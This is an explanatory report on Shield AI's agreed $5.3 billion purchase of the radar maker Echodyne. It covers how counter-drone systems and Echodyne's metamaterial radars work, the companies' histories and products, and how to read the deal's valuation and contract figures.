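# Shield AI's $5.3 billion agreement to buy the radar maker Echodyne

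## What was agreed, and the background needed to follow it

On 5 November 2026 Shield AI, an American defense company whose software flies military aircraft, agreed to buy Echodyne, a maker of compact radars that find drones. The price is up to $5.3 billion, of which $500 million depends on how Echodyne performs. The companies have a definitive agreement, meaning a signed contract, according to Shield AI's *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026). Echodyne stays a separate company until the deal closes, which Shield AI expects in early 2027, as Stanciuc reported in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (2026). Two days before the announcement, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, which put the planned rise in US defense spending in doubt, as McDougall wrote in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026).

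Shield AI was founded in 2015. Its main software product, Hivemind, flies aircraft without a remote pilot. The company also builds the V-BAT, a surveillance drone already in service, and is developing the X-BAT, an uncrewed fighter jet that takes off vertically. It has nearly 2,300 employees, more than twice as many as a year ago. According to Stanciuc, every end user of its products so far has been a government.

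Echodyne is in Kirkland, Washington, near Seattle. Bill Gates is among its backers (Bishop and Cook, 2026, *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne in $5.3B deal*). Its radars are components of counter-drone and security systems in more than 40 countries, and the US military is a customer.

### The four steps of a counter-drone system

A counter-drone system detects an object in the air, tracks it, identifies it and, where the law allows, stops it. At a stadium on match day, for example, a sensor might detect an object 800 meters to the north. Tracking links successive readings into a path, which lets the operator see that the object is heading for the stands at 15 meters per second and will arrive in under a minute. Identification determines whether it is a bird, the broadcaster's camera drone or an unauthorized aircraft.

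Detection equipment cannot determine intent or the level of threat, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a set of technical notes from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of civil flight. A person still has to judge whether a drone over a parking lot is being flown by a teenager or an attacker.

For the last step, the FAA's list of methods is long. An operator can jam the drone's control link or its satellite navigation, take over the controls, or use nets, projectiles, lasers and microwaves. The list even includes a "predatory animal". US law keeps most of these out of private hands. Private entities and most non-federal agencies may use only passive detection, according to JIATF-401's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide of March 2026. (JIATF-401 is Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that buys and coordinates US counter-drone systems,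 and UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the official term for a drone and its controls.)

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings*, tells site owners to consult a lawyer before they install anything, even for detection, because certain systems may violate federal law. For radio receivers, JIATF-401 says that measuring a signal's frequency, strength and timing is allowed, but reading the message inside it is interception. "Passive" means listening without transmitting, which describes a receiver much better than a radar, since a radar transmits by design. JIATF-401 does not explain how the limit applies to a privately owned radar. The FAA wrote in 2019 that each radar site needed its own approval to transmit.

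### What each sensor contributes, and why radar matters

Four kinds of sensor do the detecting, tracking and identifying. The table combines JIATF-401's description of how they work with the weaknesses the FAA listed.

| Sensor | What it picks up | What it contributes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflections of radio waves that it sends out itself | Position, speed and rough size of an object, whether or not the object transmits | Drones that hover or move only vertically; false alarms from other moving objects; heavy dependence on a trained operator |
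| Radio-frequency receiver | Signals that control the drone or carry its video and flight data | Type of drone, by comparison with a library of known signals; with several antennas, the direction or location of the drone or its controller | Drones that send no signal; interference from power lines, phones and other equipment |
| Camera (visible light or infrared) | Light or heat | Visual confirmation of what the object is | Needs another sensor or a person to point it; birds and passing aircraft can draw it off target |
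| Microphone | Sound of motors and propellers | Extra coverage where radar or radio detection is limited | Usually suitable only as support for other sensors |

The FAA divided these sensors by whether they can raise an alarm on their own. Radar and radio receivers usually can, so it called them primary. Cameras and microphones mostly confirm what a primary sensor has found. In practice, a radar detects an object and passes its position to a camera, which turns towards it, a process engineers call "slew to cue". This can go wrong when the radar mistakes a distant airliner for a new target and the camera follows the wrong object.

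The overwhelming majority of troublesome drone flights in the US involve common shop-bought models whose owners are careless or don't know the rules, and most radio-frequency sensors detect and track these drones effectively, according to briefing slides by CISA (2022). The slides also describe customized fixed-wing drones, which CISA associated with terrorists and paramilitary groups. These drones are larger, faster and much harder to deal with, and they can escape detection by flying on autopilot.

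A radio receiver can only detect a drone that is transmitting, so it misses one that follows a stored route with its transmitter off. The FAA distinguished two kinds of drone that can fly this way. A semi-autonomous drone follows a stored program but still carries a radio, so it may transmit and be detected at some point in the flight. A fully autonomous drone has no radio and needs no commands in the air. An operator can also avoid radio transmissions by steering through a thin optical fiber that unreels behind the drone. JIATF-401 reports that fiber links are becoming more common, as are links over LTE, the mobile-phone network, where a drone does transmit but among a great many phones.

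Radar needs only a surface on the drone that reflects its waves. Cameras and microphones do not depend on radio signals either, but a camera must already be pointed in the right direction, and the FAA doubted that either sensor could normally serve as the main alarm. Of the two primary sensors, radar and radio receivers, only radar works against a radio-silent drone. The FAA's ranking is from 2019, and the agency cautioned that equipment in this field can quickly become obsolete, so better image recognition may have narrowed the gap since. The physical reason for radar's advantage still holds. However, a radio-silent drone that hovers is difficult for both radar and receivers to detect, which is a good reason to buy more than one kind of sensor.

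### What it means for software to fly an aircraft

A drone with no link to the ground needs a system on board to fly it. These systems range from very basic to very capable, and Shield AI sells the capable kind.

A drone sent to photograph a bridge can be flown in three ways. A remote pilot can watch the video feed and send commands over a radio link, but loses control of the aircraft if the link is jammed. An autopilot can follow a list of coordinates entered before takeoff, usually by GPS. It needs no radio link, but the route won't account for a crane put up that morning, and an autopilot that relies on GPS loses its position if the satellite signal is jammed. A software pilot is given the task and its constraints, such as staying away from the town and returning with fuel left. It plans the flight as it goes, so it can find a way around the crane.

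Hivemind repeats a cycle many times during the flight. Army Technology lists the software's components, which correspond fairly closely to the parts of this cycle. State estimation works out the aircraft's position, speed and tilt. Computer vision picks out objects in the camera image, and mapping turns them into a picture of the surroundings. Path planning then uses that picture to choose a route. The software sends commands to the engine and control surfaces to follow the route, takes new readings and begins again.

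Reinforcement learning and simulation are used before the aircraft flies. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the result and adjusts itself to score higher next time. It may need an enormous number of attempts, many of them disastrous, but in a simulator the failures do no damage. The software can also learn the simulator's quirks along with the skill, so a realistic simulator is valuable to a company in this business.

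The best-known early demonstration was a simulated dogfight in August 2020, staged by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which an algorithm from the company Heron Systems beat a human pilot flying an F-16 simulator. Shield AI bought Heron the following year, and Janes reported that both firms were developing "AI pilots" for military aircraft. In a real dogfight, the software could also face damaged sensors and bad weather, and would have to work out its opponent's position for itself.

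When Shield AI agreed to buy the maker of the V-BAT drone, it announced that its Hivemind software would let the drone operate without GPS or communications and fly in coordinated groups (Shield AI, 2021). This is useful in a war in which both sides jam signals. A hostile drone that flew without communications would also be invisible to a radio receiver. The term "AI pilot" refers only to the steering, which software can handle entirely while a person decides whether to fire a weapon.

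### Two terms for reading the money

Reports on companies like Shield AI rely heavily on valuations, which are easy to misread. If a bakery chain sells new shares to investors for $20 million, and those shares make up a fifth of the company after the sale, the whole chain is valued at $100 million. This is its post-money valuation, which includes the cash it has just received. Without that cash, the chain was worth $80 million. The $100 million is calculated from the price of the new shares, and nobody has paid or promised to pay that amount for the whole chain.

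Shield AI's March 2026 fundraising works the same way. According to Shield AI (2026), the company raised $1.5 billion from investors at a post-money valuation of $12.7 billion, plus $500 million in preferred equity, shares that in this case pay a fixed return. Without the $1.5 billion, the existing business was valued at $11.2 billion. The valuation "includes the money raised", according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026). If that includes the preferred equity, the existing business was valued at $10.7 billion.

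In November 2026, Shield AI agreed to pay up to $5.3 billion for Echodyne. By coincidence, investors had valued all of Shield AI at the same amount twenty months earlier, so the figure also appears in coverage of the company's own valuation. In March 2025, Shield AI raised $240 million at that valuation, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Drone Defense Startup Shield AI Lands $5.3 Billion Valuation* (2025).

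Some government contracts state a maximum value, but the government may order much less. Suppose a city signs a five-year contract for up to $10 million of road salt. It orders $600,000 worth in the first winter, which is cold, and none in the second, which is mild. After two years the supplier has sold $600,000 of salt, and the city may never order the remaining $9.4 million. This is a ceiling contract, formally called an indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contract. In the federal version, the government also commits to a minimum order, which can be very small compared with the ceiling.

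Echodyne has an IDIQ contract worth up to $250 million to support counter-drone operations under a program called Domestic Shield, as Swagath reported in *Echodyne lands IDIQ contract for US Domestic Shield programme* (2026). The $250 million is a ceiling, so it cannot be read as Echodyne's revenue. Domestic Shield is a JIATF-401 program unrelated to Shield AI, although Shield AI calls itself "Shield" in its announcement of the purchase.

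### Timeline

- 2014: Echodyne starts up in the Seattle area.
- 2015: Shield AI starts up.
- August 2020: Heron Systems' software beats a human pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfight.
- 22 July 2021: Shield AI announces that it has bought Heron Systems.
- 28 July 2021: Shield AI agrees to buy Martin UAV, the maker of the V-BAT, for an undisclosed price.
- April 2024: Shield AI agrees to buy Sentient Vision Systems, an Australian company that was helping it upgrade its drones, as Beltran reported in *$2.8 billion startup cofounded by Navy SEAL to buy Australian firm* (2024).
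- 6 March 2025: Shield AI's valuation reaches $5.3 billion.
- 26 March 2026: Shield AI announces the $12.7 billion valuation and a plan to buy Aechelon Technology, a simulation company.
- June 2026: Shield AI completes that purchase, which Prus covered in *Shield AI completes acquisition of Aechelon to integrate advanced simulation*.
- 1 October 2026: News appears of Echodyne's ceiling contract under Domestic Shield.
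- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress. On the same day Trevithick (2026), in *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled*, describes the first X-BAT prototype.
- 5 November 2026: Shield AI announces the agreement to buy Echodyne.
- End of December 2026: Shield AI's deadline for the X-BAT's first flight, according to Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* (2026).

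## How Echodyne built a small radar that finds drones

Radars that could pick out a small drone existed long before Echodyne. Some of the best cost more than $10 million each and a few cost $100 million, co-founder Tom Driscoll told NextGen Defense. No army can put one on every truck, and a handful of $100 drones could destroy one. Echodyne set out to make radars with most of the same abilities that were cheap and light enough to put nearly everywhere. It mainly changed the antenna.

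### From invisibility cloaks to a radar company

The antenna came out of research on metamaterials, artificial structures with a repeating pattern smaller than the wavelength of the waves that hit them. The shape of the pattern, more than the material, determines how the waves behave. Driscoll earned a PhD in the field at the University of California San Diego, in a group that included the physicist David Smith, and then worked at Duke University. In an interview with McHale (2024), *Metamaterials for military radar, invisibility cloaks, and more*, Driscoll recalled that Duke was known for an "invisibility cloak" that bent microwaves around an object.

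Cloaks had no obvious market. Driscoll moved to Intellectual Ventures, an invention and patent company in the Seattle area, to look for profitable uses of metamaterials, and settled on antennas. Driscoll ran its metamaterials center. Eben Frankenberg, the company's chief operating officer, oversaw turning inventions into new companies, according to Xconomy's *Metamaterials Moguls*.

The two founded Echodyne in December 2014, with Frankenberg as chief executive and Driscoll as chief technology officer. It was the fourth company spun out of Intellectual Ventures. Echodyne (2014) announced that Bill Gates and Madrona Venture Group led the first investment round, which also included Vulcan Capital, Lux Capital and the Kresge Foundation. The round raised $15 million, according to Duke University's *Echodyne Spins Out from Intellectual Ventures*.

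At first the company had a technique but no settled market. Xconomy's *Echodyne Targets Drones, Self-Driving Cars with Metamaterials Radar* (2015) reported that it had 13 employees in March 2015 and was considering aerial drones, military uses and self-driving cars. Its first product, in December 2015, was an evaluation antenna that other companies could build into their own radars (Echodyne (2015)). Driscoll told McHale that the company sent these kits to people in many fields to prove that the technique worked and to learn what each field needed and how many radars it might buy.

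Echodyne released two commercial radars in 2017. EchoFlight is mounted on a drone and warns it of other aircraft. EchoGuard sits on the ground and looks for drones, such as ones that hobbyists fly too close to airports or smugglers fly into prisons. Gates and Paul Allen, the co-founders of Microsoft, invested more money that year. Echodyne said the Department of Homeland Security was already using its radar on drones patrolling the US border, according to Fortune (2017).

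EchoGuard was also used on the ground at the border. The defense company Anduril, an early customer, put the first unit on one of its surveillance towers, where the radar showed the camera where to point. Driscoll says the tower caught about ten times as many illegal crossings in the first week as it had before. His account is a supplier's anecdote, but it is plausible because a camera needs something to point it. Another buyer used an Echodyne radar to measure the speed of golf balls.

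### How a radar finds and tracks a target

A radar locates border crossers, golf balls and drones in the same four steps, using the radio waves they reflect. In the stadium example, the drone is 800 meters away and approaching at 15 meters per second.

**Distance.** The radar sends out a short pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the 1,600-meter round trip to a drone 800 meters away takes 5.3 millionths of a second. The radar multiplies half that delay by the speed of light to get the distance.

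Some radars transmit continuously instead. A continuous wave at a constant frequency can reveal speed but not distance, because nothing marks when any part of the wave left the antenna. To measure distance, these radars usually raise the frequency steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay. If the frequency rises by 100 megahertz every millisecond, an echo from a stationary object 800 meters away returns at a frequency 533 kilohertz lower than the one being transmitted.

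Radar measures speed using the Doppler shift, a change in the frequency of the reflected waves. An approaching object squeezes the waves together, which raises their frequency, and a receding one stretches them, which lowers it. The shift equals twice the object's speed towards or away from the radar, divided by the wavelength. Echodyne's larger radar, EchoShield, uses a wavelength of about 1.9 centimeters, so a drone approaching at 15 meters per second shifts the echo by about 1,600 hertz. A drone that circles the radar at a constant distance produces no shift from its body.

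The radar finds a target's direction by concentrating its power in a narrow beam, so an echo must have come from roughly where the beam was pointing. EchoGuard's beam is 2 degrees wide and 6 degrees tall, according to Echodyne's product description (2024). At 800 meters, the beam covers an area about 28 meters wide and 84 meters tall, which is too coarse for aiming a camera with a long lens. To locate the target more precisely, the radar points the beam at several slightly different positions around it and compares the strength of the echoes, a technique called sequential lobing. Echodyne says this makes EchoGuard accurate to a little under 1 degree horizontally and about 1.5 degrees vertically.

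**Tracking.** Software predicts where the object will be next and checks for an echo near that point. Echodyne's radars update each track ten times a second, and the example drone moves 1.5 meters between updates. During that time, the beam also has to keep searching the rest of the sky. EchoGuard covers a field 120 degrees wide and 80 degrees tall, or about 800 beam positions, so a complete search would take 0.8 seconds if each position took a millisecond. The main reason to steer the beam electronically is that a motorized dish could not keep interrupting its search to revisit 20 separate targets.

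### Why small drones are hard to detect at a distance

The radar range equation gives the greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object:

R = [P × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × S)]^(1/4)

P is the transmitted power. G is the antenna's gain, meaning how strongly it concentrates that power in one direction. λ is the wavelength, and S is the weakest echo the receiver can pick out of the noise. σ is the radar cross-section, a measure in square meters of how much of the wave an object sends back. It depends on the object's shape, material and angle as well as its size. This form of the equation assumes one antenna for sending and receiving and leaves out losses in the equipment and the air.

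The fourth root is there because the wave spreads out twice. On the way out, its power per square meter falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads the same way on the return trip, so the power that reaches the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance.

Suppose a radar can detect an object with a cross-section of 1 square meter at 10 kilometers. A small quadcopter might have a cross-section of 0.01 square meters, a hundredth as much. The fourth root of 0.01 is about 0.32, so the same radar detects the quadcopter at about 3.2 kilometers.

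Echodyne's brochure *Radar for the Future Force* shows a sample readout for a fixed-wing drone 7.3 kilometers away with a cross-section of about half a square meter. By a similar calculation, the 0.01-square-meter quadcopter would have to come within 2.7 kilometers to return an equally strong echo.

The fourth-root relationship between range and power is also the best argument for small radars. Halving a radar's range cuts the power it needs to a sixteenth, if nothing else changes. Four half-range radars therefore cover about the same area as one full-range radar with a quarter of the total power. They can also look around buildings from several sides, and an enemy has to find and destroy all four. But each needs its own steerable antenna, so the plan only makes sense if those antennas are cheap.

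### Steering a beam with modules, and with switches

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have worked on steering radar beams electronically since the late 1950s, according to *The Development of Phased-Array Radar Technology*, by Fenn, Temme and colleagues. A phased array is a flat panel of small antenna elements, usually half a wavelength apart. If all the elements transmit in step, their waves add up straight ahead of the panel. With half-wavelength spacing, turning the beam 20 degrees to one side requires each element to lag its neighbor by about 62 degrees of phase, roughly a sixth of a wave cycle. The waves then add up in the new direction and largely cancel in the others.

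In an active phased array, every element has its own electronics to shift the phase and amplify the signal, which makes the design flexible, powerful and expensive. In *Leveraging Metamaterials Antennas for Low-Cost Phased Array Radar Solutions*, Roy, Maese and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a round weather-radar antenna 1 meter across, with a beam about 2 degrees wide. Such an antenna needs about 3,000 elements. At an optimistic price of $1,000 for the chips serving each group of four elements, the chips alone would cost $750,000.

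Echodyne's Metamaterials Electronically Scanned Array (MESA) antenna has no phase shifters. Driscoll described it to McHale as a much denser grid, with cells about a tenth of a wavelength apart, in which software turns each cell on or off. *Analysis of a Waveguide-Fed Metasurface Antenna* (Smith, Yurduseven and colleagues, 2017) explains how such crude controls can form a beam in this general type of antenna. Smith is from Driscoll's old research group.

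A radio wave runs along a channel beneath the cells. Because the wave takes time to travel, it reaches each cell at a different phase. Every phase the antenna might need is therefore available somewhere along the channel, and the controller only has to open the cells where the phase is right and close the rest.

The paper's example is a strip 48 centimeters long, operating at 10 gigahertz, with 160 cells spaced 3 millimeters apart. The wave in the channel repeats every 12 millimeters, or four cells. To send a beam straight ahead, the controller opens cells in a pattern that also repeats every 12 millimeters, with about two open and two closed. A pattern that repeats every 13.9 millimeters turns the beam 20 degrees to one side. The grid has to be this dense because cells half a wavelength apart would offer too few phases to choose from.

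Each cell is a small resonant circuit. The radar engineer Eli Brookner explained in Microwave Journal how a similar antenna from the company Kymeta works: a cell lets the signal out when its resonance matches the signal's frequency, and blocks it when a control voltage shifts the resonance away. Kymeta's satellite antennas used liquid crystals to shift the resonance. Radar needs much faster switching, around a millionth of a second, and Echodyne's first antenna steered its beam in less than that.

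Echodyne's metamaterial antenna is a printed circuit board with ordinary electronic parts on it. Frankenberg told Xconomy that leaving out the individual phase shifters and amplifiers saves money on both the parts and the equipment to cool them.

The overall cost saving is less certain. Driscoll told NextGen Defense that the approach was 10 to 100 times cheaper than any attempt at a classic phased array. Roy and colleagues estimate that their own weather radar, which uses commercially available metamaterial antennas, cuts the cost by a factor of at least ten, with a "modest sacrifice in performance". Like Driscoll, they have a product to promote, but their estimate comes from outside Echodyne and agrees with the low end of his range. This is good evidence that the saving is large, though only Driscoll's statement supports a factor of 100.

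An open cell rarely has exactly the right phase, and these errors send some power into side lobes, which are weaker beams in unwanted directions. The echo from a truck or a hillside in a side lobe can then seem to come from the wrong place. In the example strip, switching from finely graded cells to plain on-off cells raised the side lobes overall, though it barely changed the strongest one next to the main beam.

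The wave in the channel also weakens as it travels, because each open cell lets some of it out. The far end of the antenna then contributes little, so the antenna performs like a shorter one. When Smith and colleagues included this effect, the beam widened from 3.7 to 4.6 degrees. If the gain fell in proportion, the radar would lose about 10% of its range, according to the range equation.

Limited power is probably the larger drawback. In an active array each element has its own amplifier, so a bigger antenna also transmits more power. Cells that only pass or block a wave add no power, so it all has to come from a shared transmitter. This suits a radar with a range of a few kilometers much better than one with a range of hundreds. In 2024 Driscoll saw an opportunity to build a longer-range, higher-power radar for the military, so Echodyne evidently does not think the technique limits it to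 its present range.

### What Echodyne says its radars can do

One of the two main ground radars weighs 15 times as much as the other. All the figures in the table are Echodyne's own. The ranges come from its 2023 data sheets for EchoShield (*EchoShield*, 2023) and EchoGuard (Echodyne, 2023), and the rest come from its 2026 brochure. The Phantom 4 is a camera drone that weighs under 1.5 kilograms, and the Matrice 600 is a much larger drone with six rotors.

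| Manufacturer's figure | EchoGuard | EchoShield |
|---|---|---|
| Range against a Phantom 4 | Over 1 km | Over 3 km |
| Range against a Matrice 600 | Over 1.4 km | Over 6 km |
| Field of view | 120° wide, 80° tall | 130° wide, 90° tall |
| Weight | 1.25 kg | 19.2 kg |
| Power use | 50 W | Under 250 W |
| Frequency band | K band, 24.45–24.65 GHz in the US | Ku band, 15.4–16.6 GHz |
| Objects tracked at once | Up to 20 | Over 1,000 |

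EchoFlight, the airborne model, has the same field of view as EchoGuard and weighs 819 grams. None of the three radars covers a full circle by itself. For all-round cover, Echodyne describes a mount with four EchoShield panels, which two soldiers can set up in under an hour. The four panels alone weigh about 77 kilograms.

The ranges on Echodyne's data sheets are rough. On EchoShield's sheet, the larger drone is detectable at twice the distance of the smaller one, which by the range equation means its radar cross-section is 16 times as large. EchoGuard's sheet implies a factor of only about four for the same two drones. The different frequencies may explain part of the gap, and because the sheets give ranges as "over" a certain distance, the actual ranges could be much longer. In 2020, Janes gave EchoGuard's range as 900 meters against a Phantom 4 but only 200 meters against a pocket-sized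 drone, which could cover that distance in about 13 seconds by flying straight at the radar at 15 meters per second.

A range figure doesn't show how often the radar misses a drone or raises a false alarm, which a buyer would also want to know. Echodyne's 2024 document includes a screenshot of EchoShield classifying drones at a military swarm demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that spring. The setting was demanding, but the company chose the screenshot and gave no detection rate with it. The drones shown were also in the Pentagon's groups 2 and 3, which start at about 10 kilograms, so they were far bigger than a Phantom 4.

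### Clutter, low flight and swarms

A drone can hide from radar behind a building at no cost, so Driscoll overstated the case in arguing that stealth is pretty much the only way to defeat radar and that no cheap form of it exists.

Drones can hide from a short-range radar by flying very low behind trees, walls and small hills. If a radar stands on a 3-meter mast, 200 meters from a building 10 meters high, the building hides any drone directly behind it that is 1 kilometer from the radar and below 38 meters. The curve of the Earth hardly matters at these distances, because over flat, open ground the same radar would have a clear line to a drone 5 meters up at well over 10 kilometers, far beyond its range.

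Even with a clear view, a radar has trouble distinguishing a low drone from the ground. EchoGuard's beam is about 105 meters tall at 1 kilometer, so a beam aimed at a drone 20 meters up also hits the ground, which returns a far stronger echo. Part of the signal may also bounce off the ground on its way to or from the drone, which distorts the height measurement.

Radars filter out ground clutter mainly by using the Doppler shift. The ground does not move, so software can discard echoes with no shift and keep the rest. This works well over a field but less well in a city, where cars move at the speed of drones. Driscoll said Echodyne's software still needed work for dense cities, with their cars and power lines, and for sea waves.

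The same filter can remove a hovering drone. Echodyne says EchoGuard can still detect one from its spinning rotors, at about 250 meters for a Phantom 4 and 500 meters for a Matrice 600. The Phantom 4 range is about a quarter of the data sheet's figure of over 1 kilometer. By the fourth-power rule, a hovering Phantom 4 returns less than 1/250 as much usable echo as a moving one.

A radar can have trouble telling the drones in a swarm apart. At a distance of 1 kilometer, EchoGuard's beam is 35 meters wide, so two drones 20 meters apart can both fit inside it. The radar can separate them only if they differ enough in distance or speed, and drones in formation may not. Each extra target also takes time away from searching. EchoGuard can track up to 20 targets, which is enough for a stadium on most days, but an attack or a passing flock of birds could quickly exceed that limit. EchoShield can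 track more than 1,000, which makes it a much better choice for a military base.

### Telling drones from birds

Birds are the hardest targets to tell from small drones because the two are alike in nearly everything a basic radar measures. They can be about the same size, fly at the same heights and move at the same speeds, but they have different moving parts.

A drone's body produces one Doppler shift, but its propeller blades produce many more, because at any moment some are moving towards the radar and others away from it. Engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler. The tip of a 12-centimeter blade turning 100 times a second moves at 75 meters per second, which at EchoShield's wavelength shifts the echo by up to 8,000 hertz in either direction. A bird's wing might move at 3 meters per second relative to its body, shifting the echo by around 320 hertz, and it beats far more slowly than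 a propeller turns. On a chart of Doppler shift against time, a quadcopter appears as a broad, rapidly flickering band and a flapping bird as a slow ripple.

Drones and birds are harder to tell apart in practice. A gliding bird produces no ripple, and plastic blades reflect so weakly that their signal is lost in noise at distances where the drone's body is still easy to detect. Echodyne says that EchoGuard's built-in classifier works within 400 to 500 meters, less than half the radar's range against a Phantom 4. The radar would track a drone approaching at 15 meters per second for over a minute before it arrived, but could estimate whether it was a drone or a bird only in the last half minute. Echodyne claims that EchoShield can classify objects at its full tracking range, which would be one of the main reasons to buy the larger radar.

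A classifier is software that learns from examples how to tell objects apart. Engineers record many echoes from known objects and label each one as a bird, drone, vehicle or aircraft. The software adjusts itself until its output matches the labels, and engineers then test it on recordings it has not processed before. The classifier can use micro-Doppler along with the object's speed, path and echo strength. EchoGuard attaches the result to each track as a probability that the object is a drone.

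Driscoll told NextGen Defense that Echodyne uses machine learning mainly for this task and conventional algorithms for most of its other signal processing, partly because engineers can find out why a conventional algorithm went wrong. Driscoll considers collecting and labeling good data the hard part. A classifier trained on quadcopters may do badly on a fixed-wing drone with one small propeller, or on a species of bird that was not in the training recordings.

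Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms, because birds are much more common than drones. Suppose a radar tracks 500 birds and one drone in a day, and its classifier is right 98% of the time. It will probably identify the drone, but it will also label about ten birds as drones, so about ten of the day's eleven alarms will be false. The camera check is therefore still important, as is the radar's accuracy in pointing the camera.

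### The turn to counter-drone work, and the factory

Counter-drone work had been half of Echodyne's first product launch. When EchoShield came out in 2021, its first software gave priority to finding drones "based on market demand", according to Echodyne (2021). By early 2024 counter-drone work was the company's largest market. Driscoll told McHale that 95% to 98% of its business came from the military, civilian federal agencies such as the border service, and critical infrastructure such as prisons, airports and stadiums. Self-driving cars, one of its intended markets in 2015, were no longer a focus.

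Echodyne usually sells its radar to companies that add cameras, software and weapons to make a complete counter-drone system. This helps explain how a fairly small manufacturer's products reached more than 40 countries. Its customers include Anduril, Axon, Moog and Northrop Grumman, according to a company announcement in sUAS News, *Echodyne Opens New Manufacturing Facility to Meet Surging Global Demand* (2026). Northrop Grumman is also an investor, as are the venture firm NEA and the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford.

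Echodyne is the main radar supplier for a drone-detection system that Trust Automation is delivering to the US Air Force under a contract worth up to $490 million. Because Trust Automation holds the contract, Echodyne can expect only part of whatever the Air Force orders, which may total less than $490 million. Echodyne itself holds the Domestic Shield contract that Swagath reported.

In September 2026 Echodyne announced that Norway's Kongsberg had chosen its radars for the Protector RS4 and RS6, two remote weapon stations with guns that a crew aims and fires from inside a vehicle. Their designers did not originally have drones in mind, but Frankenberg said the radar would make them effective against drones (Adamowski, 2026, *US radar maker Echodyne mulls European production as drone warfare fuels demand*). An army that already owns such guns could find adding the radar much cheaper than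 buying a new weapon.

The prospect of orders like these made production the next constraint. In early 2024, Driscoll said Echodyne shipped radars within a week of an order. By July 2026, Frankenberg said customers wanted more radars "as fast as possible". Other makers of small, affordable radars were also rushing to meet demand around the world, according to *In ‘red hot’ counter-drone market, Echodyne CEO sees radar demand boom* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

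Echodyne opened a new $40 million factory in Washington State that month. It covers 86,350 square feet, including 12,000 square feet of warehouse space. The company planned to move all its manufacturing there from its headquarters over the following months. It expected the site to create more than 100 jobs, and up to 200 at full capacity.

The factory will "eventually" be able to make more than 30,000 radars a year. That capacity is a poor guide to how many radars Echodyne makes or has orders for. It also covers the whole product range, including both the 819-gram EchoFlight and the 19-kilogram EchoShield, so the revenue from 30,000 radars would depend heavily on which models were sold.

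The investment comes to about $1,300 for each radar the plant can make in a year, which is very little for military equipment. This fits Echodyne's description of its antenna as a circuit board that can be made with ordinary commercial methods, although a full year of output would be better evidence. Frankenberg told Adamowski that the plant is also a template, because the company now knows which machines, workstations and staff another one would need. European governments want more of their equipment made locally, and in September 2026 Echodyne was considering where in Europe to build.

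## How Shield AI grew from one small drone to aircraft, software and simulation

Shield AI's first product was a quadcopter that could search a building without a pilot. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, started the company in 2015 with his brother Ryan and the engineer Andrew Reiter. Ryan Tseng had already sold a wireless-charging company to the chipmaker Qualcomm. Reiter had worked for five years at Draper Laboratory, where he helped develop guidance systems that combine a camera with motion sensors, as Beltran reported.

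Venture capital firms rarely backed companies that sold mainly to the military in those years. Shield AI's founders turned down a $5 million offer that required the company to drop its military plans and sell to civilians, according to *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025).

### From Nova to V-BAT

The quadcopter, Nova, flew into the most dangerous parts of a building ahead of the soldiers and looked for hidden fighters. Walls weaken both GPS and radio signals, so a drone that depends on them is of little use a few rooms in. Israeli forces flew Nova into Hamas's tunnels under Gaza in October 2023. Shield AI has since discontinued it. Ryan Tseng told Mathews that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, and in 2021 the company bought Martin UAV to get a larger drone, the V-BAT. (Heron Systems, which it bought the same month, brought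 the software that had won DARPA's simulated dogfight.)

The V-BAT is about 9 feet tall and stands on its tail. A propeller inside a ring-shaped duct lifts it straight up. It then tilts over and flies on its wings for up to 13 hours and as high as 18,000 feet. It needs no runway or catapult, which makes it useful on ships. The US Navy wants engines that run on the heavy fuels its ships already carry, so Shield AI paid for a new engine that does. The new engine averages 33 horsepower, compared with about 25 for the gasoline engines on earlier models, according to Janes.

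A V-BAT costs about $1 million, but nearly all of Shield AI's contracts with the US military are for a service in which the company's own crews fly the drones. The Coast Guard has a contract of this kind worth up to $198 million. In July 2025 it tested the V-BAT for four days aboard the cutter Midgett, and the drone met every requirement, according to the research firm Sacra. The Dutch navy bought 12 V-BATs, equipped eight ships for them and declared the system operational in March 2026. A month later Shield AI (2026) announced that it could compete for up to $800 million in surveillance orders from the US Navy. Several other companies can also compete for them, so Shield AI's share could be small.

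Shield AI bought Sentient Vision Systems in 2024 to improve the V-BAT's ability to find targets. The Australian company had about 50 employees and made ViDAR, a system that searches camera images for small objects. Brandon Tseng told Beltran that it can detect a target from "just a couple pixels". This helps because each pixel in a wide view covers a large area. If an image 4,000 pixels across covers 60 degrees, one pixel spans about 2.6 meters at a distance of 10 kilometers, and an 8-meter boat is about three pixels long. A person watching the video would probably miss it. According to Beltran, an aircraft that normally searches 300 square nautical miles an hour can search up to 2,000 with the two companies' joint product. That is a best-case figure, like most of those for the V-BAT.

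### How Hivemind turns sensor readings into flight

Without GPS, Hivemind first has to work out where the aircraft is. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and software adds these up to estimate the distance flown, but the errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 meters per second squared too high, the estimated position is 18 meters off after one minute and 1.8 kilometers off after ten. Software can correct this with a camera. It picks out fixed points in the image, such as the corner of a window or a road junction, and calculates how the aircraft moved from their shift between frames. Reiter had worked on this kind of guidance at Draper.

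The software also needs a model of its surroundings. A common method in robotics divides space into small cubes and gives each one a probability of being solid, which rises or falls with every new reading. Mathews says Hivemind can use infrared cameras, radar, satellites and radio receivers. The important objects in the model were walls and doors for Nova, and for a V-BAT they would be things like a missile site and the area its missiles can reach.

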